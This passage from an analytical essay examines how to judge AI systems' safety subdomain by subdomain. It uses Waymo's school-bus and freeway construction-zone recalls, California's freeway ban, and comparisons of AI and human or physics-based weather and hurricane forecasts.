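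This shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty update was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have collected incidents for much longer afterwards, while Waymo's fleet was growing. Suppose there were 20 illegal passes in the eight weeks before the fix and 24 in the next 32 weeks of school. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the true numbers are not public. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

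### Why the crash figures gave no warning

Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, so the fault did not show up in crash statistics. The lack of collisions is not strong evidence that the passes were safe. Even if one illegal pass in a hundred injured a child, there would be an 83% chance that 19 passes injured nobody.

Regulators learned of the problem because other people had cameras. A member of the public filmed the car in Atlanta, and the bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Waymo's cars also have cameras, and the company found its first known case, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Crashes are too rare to be a useful measure of safety in a small part of driving. Counting a dangerous behaviour directly is more useful, provided that somebody can see it.

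### Whether the cars are worse than people

To compare the cars with people near school buses, one would need this figure for both:

illegal passes / times a vehicle met a stopped school bus

A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, the number of times the system faced the situation. If Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses 19 times in 1,000 encounters, the rate would be 1.9%, but in 20,000 encounters it would be about 0.1%. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. No answer appears to be public.

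How often human drivers pass school buses illegally is also unclear. NHTSA's recall report mentions that Waymo's safety board looked at this rate, but it gives no figure. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo said after the November fix that it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo does not seem to have published the evidence.

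Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks bus drivers across the country to count violations on one day each year, and it has recently estimated roughly 40 million illegal passes per school year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that would be one illegal pass for every 80,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would make 19 illegal passes in about 1.5 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, and they probably drove more than 1.5 million of those in the autumn term of 2025.

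This rough calculation suggests that the cars may have been no worse than people. It is far from a proper comparison, because miles driven are a poor proxy for encounters with school buses. Waymo's cars may drive less than other vehicles at school times, or on different roads, and the counts come from different sources. The January incident at least shows that the human baseline is not high, because five other vehicles also passed that bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

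So the evidence does not establish whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people near school buses. If the standard is subdomain superiority, Waymo has yet to meet it here. A regulator can still act on a known fault that breaks the law and endangers children without waiting for an answer.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at the start and end of the school day until it had fixed the problem of its cars sometimes misjudging school buses. Waymo refused. The rule would have been easy to follow, because a car with this problem can still check its location and the time.

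### The freeway ban

Waymo lost permission for one part of the work, freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's cars had been carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks in April 2026, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven more Waymos drove between cones into closed lanes, this time in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

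The new software was supposed to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight compared with other hazards and slow down near them. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. At about the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on another Bay Area freeway.

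California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the cars kept carrying passengers, mainly on local roads.

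Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no remedy yet. The other concerned intersections where a police officer directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software to address this second problem, so it kept operating its cars at such intersections.

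News reports give different vehicle counts for these actions, partly because they mix up the recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes one report that gave 3,871 for November, the number from the earlier freeway recall. The table uses the figures from the federal filings, with the last row taken from Rivers's quotation of the recall documents.

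| Federal action | Date | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| First school-bus investigation | October 2025 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| School-bus recall | December 2025 | 3,067 |
| First freeway recall | July 2026 | 3,871 |
| Inquiry into the school-bus fix | November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Closed-lane and traffic-control recalls | November 2026 | 4,488 each |

### Withdrawing permission for one subdomain

California's order removed one subdomain, freeways, and left the rest of the service running. Utah's staged approvals work in the opposite direction, giving an AI permission for one group of drugs at a time. Removing only freeways was practical because a car can identify them in advance and plan a route around them, which it can't do for every school bus.

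The ban covers much more than the weakness, since most freeway driving involves no closed lanes. A narrower rule, such as "stay out of roadworks", would have required the cars to recognise roadworks, and Waymo's earlier report lists failure to recognise a construction zone as one cause. The cars could avoid planned closures if they had a reliable list, and Waymo tried something like this in the summer, but a list cannot include a lane that the police closed a minute ago. When a system cannot recognise the cases it handles badly, the only safe option may be to keep it out of a wider category that it can recognise.

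Waymo set another such limit in spring 2026, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. As a temporary remedy, it tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026).

Limiting where a driverless car may drive also creates risks. The Waymo that stopped on US 101 had strayed outside its permitted area. According to Understanding AI, a passenger in Miami reported in March 2026 that roadworks had brought their car to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked suddenly and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes. A driverless car needs a safe way to leave a forbidden area as well as a rule against entering it.

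Nobody has shown that the cars were worse than people on freeways either. People also drive into roadworks, and Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many closures they met. The filing on the first freeway recall lists 13 entries into roadworks over 38 days in April and May, and the later recall covers 11 over 40 days in October and November. The summer update may have helped a good deal if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, but it did very little if they drove about the same distance.

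The 13 entries in the spring happened on three days, with seven on a single day. Cars with identical software may all make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers make different ones. Seven cars that enter one closure are therefore statistically closer to a single failure than to seven independent ones, although each car is a separate danger to the people working there. Fleets with shared software need a way to warn or stop the other cars as soon as the first one makes a mistake.

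California based its decision on repeated danger to road workers and the failure of an earlier fix, not on a comparison with people. Suspending permission on those grounds seems reasonable, since a valid comparison could have taken months. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Restoring permission is a separate decision, and it would be good to require the missing figures first: freeway miles, closures encountered and closures entered.

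### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting already has the kind of figures that driving lacks. Every forecast names a time and place, within days anyone can check it against what happened, and nobody has to estimate how many storms went unreported. An AI model and a human forecaster can predict the same storm from the same starting time, so neither gets easier cases.

Hurricane forecasts also divide naturally into parts. Forecasters separately score a storm's track (where its centre goes) and its intensity (how strong its winds are), for each number of days ahead. The relative improvement on any of these is

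1 − (AI's average error / official forecast's average error)

In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's errors in forecasting storm tracks five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than the official ones, but its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate.

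An overall score for "hurricane forecasting" would have combined the model's clear lead on a storm's path with its tie on wind speed. Because the results are separate, the center can rely heavily on the model for the path and less for the wind speed. People on the coast need the path forecast to know who should leave and the wind forecast to know how much damage to expect.

Part of one season contains few storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way, so hundreds of forecasts may amount to only a handful of independent tests. The news agency AFP also reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the center has used AI models since June 2025, so its forecasters may have matched the model on intensity partly with AI's help. The comparison is still the right one for deciding whether to replace the present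 service, but it cannot show how the forecasters would do without AI.

### Record-breaking weather

Scoring every forecast can still hide a weakness if nobody examines the rare cases separately. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025) examined extreme weather separately. They compared several leading AI models, which learn patterns from past weather, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which uses equations for air, heat and water to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

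The AI models, which included GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, had outperformed the physics-based model on many standard tests, but the physics-based model did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. They also predicted fewer records than occurred. Counting predicted records is important because scoring only the records that happened would reward a model that constantly predicted extreme weather.

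The likely reason is that record-breaking weather is more extreme than anything in the training data. The equations of physics still apply in a heatwave hotter than any before it, but patterns learned from milder ones may not. The AI models in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. They were also compared with physics-based models rather than with people, although human forecasters have long relied on physics-based models.

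Nobody knows for certain in advance which days will break a weather record, so "record-breaking days" cannot be a subdomain in the way that freeways can. A weather service can approximate one by running both an AI model and a physics-based model and having a forecaster look more carefully whenever either predicts conditions near a local record. Because the AI models tend to underestimate extremes, the service should not choose a mild AI forecast over a severe physics-based one without that check.
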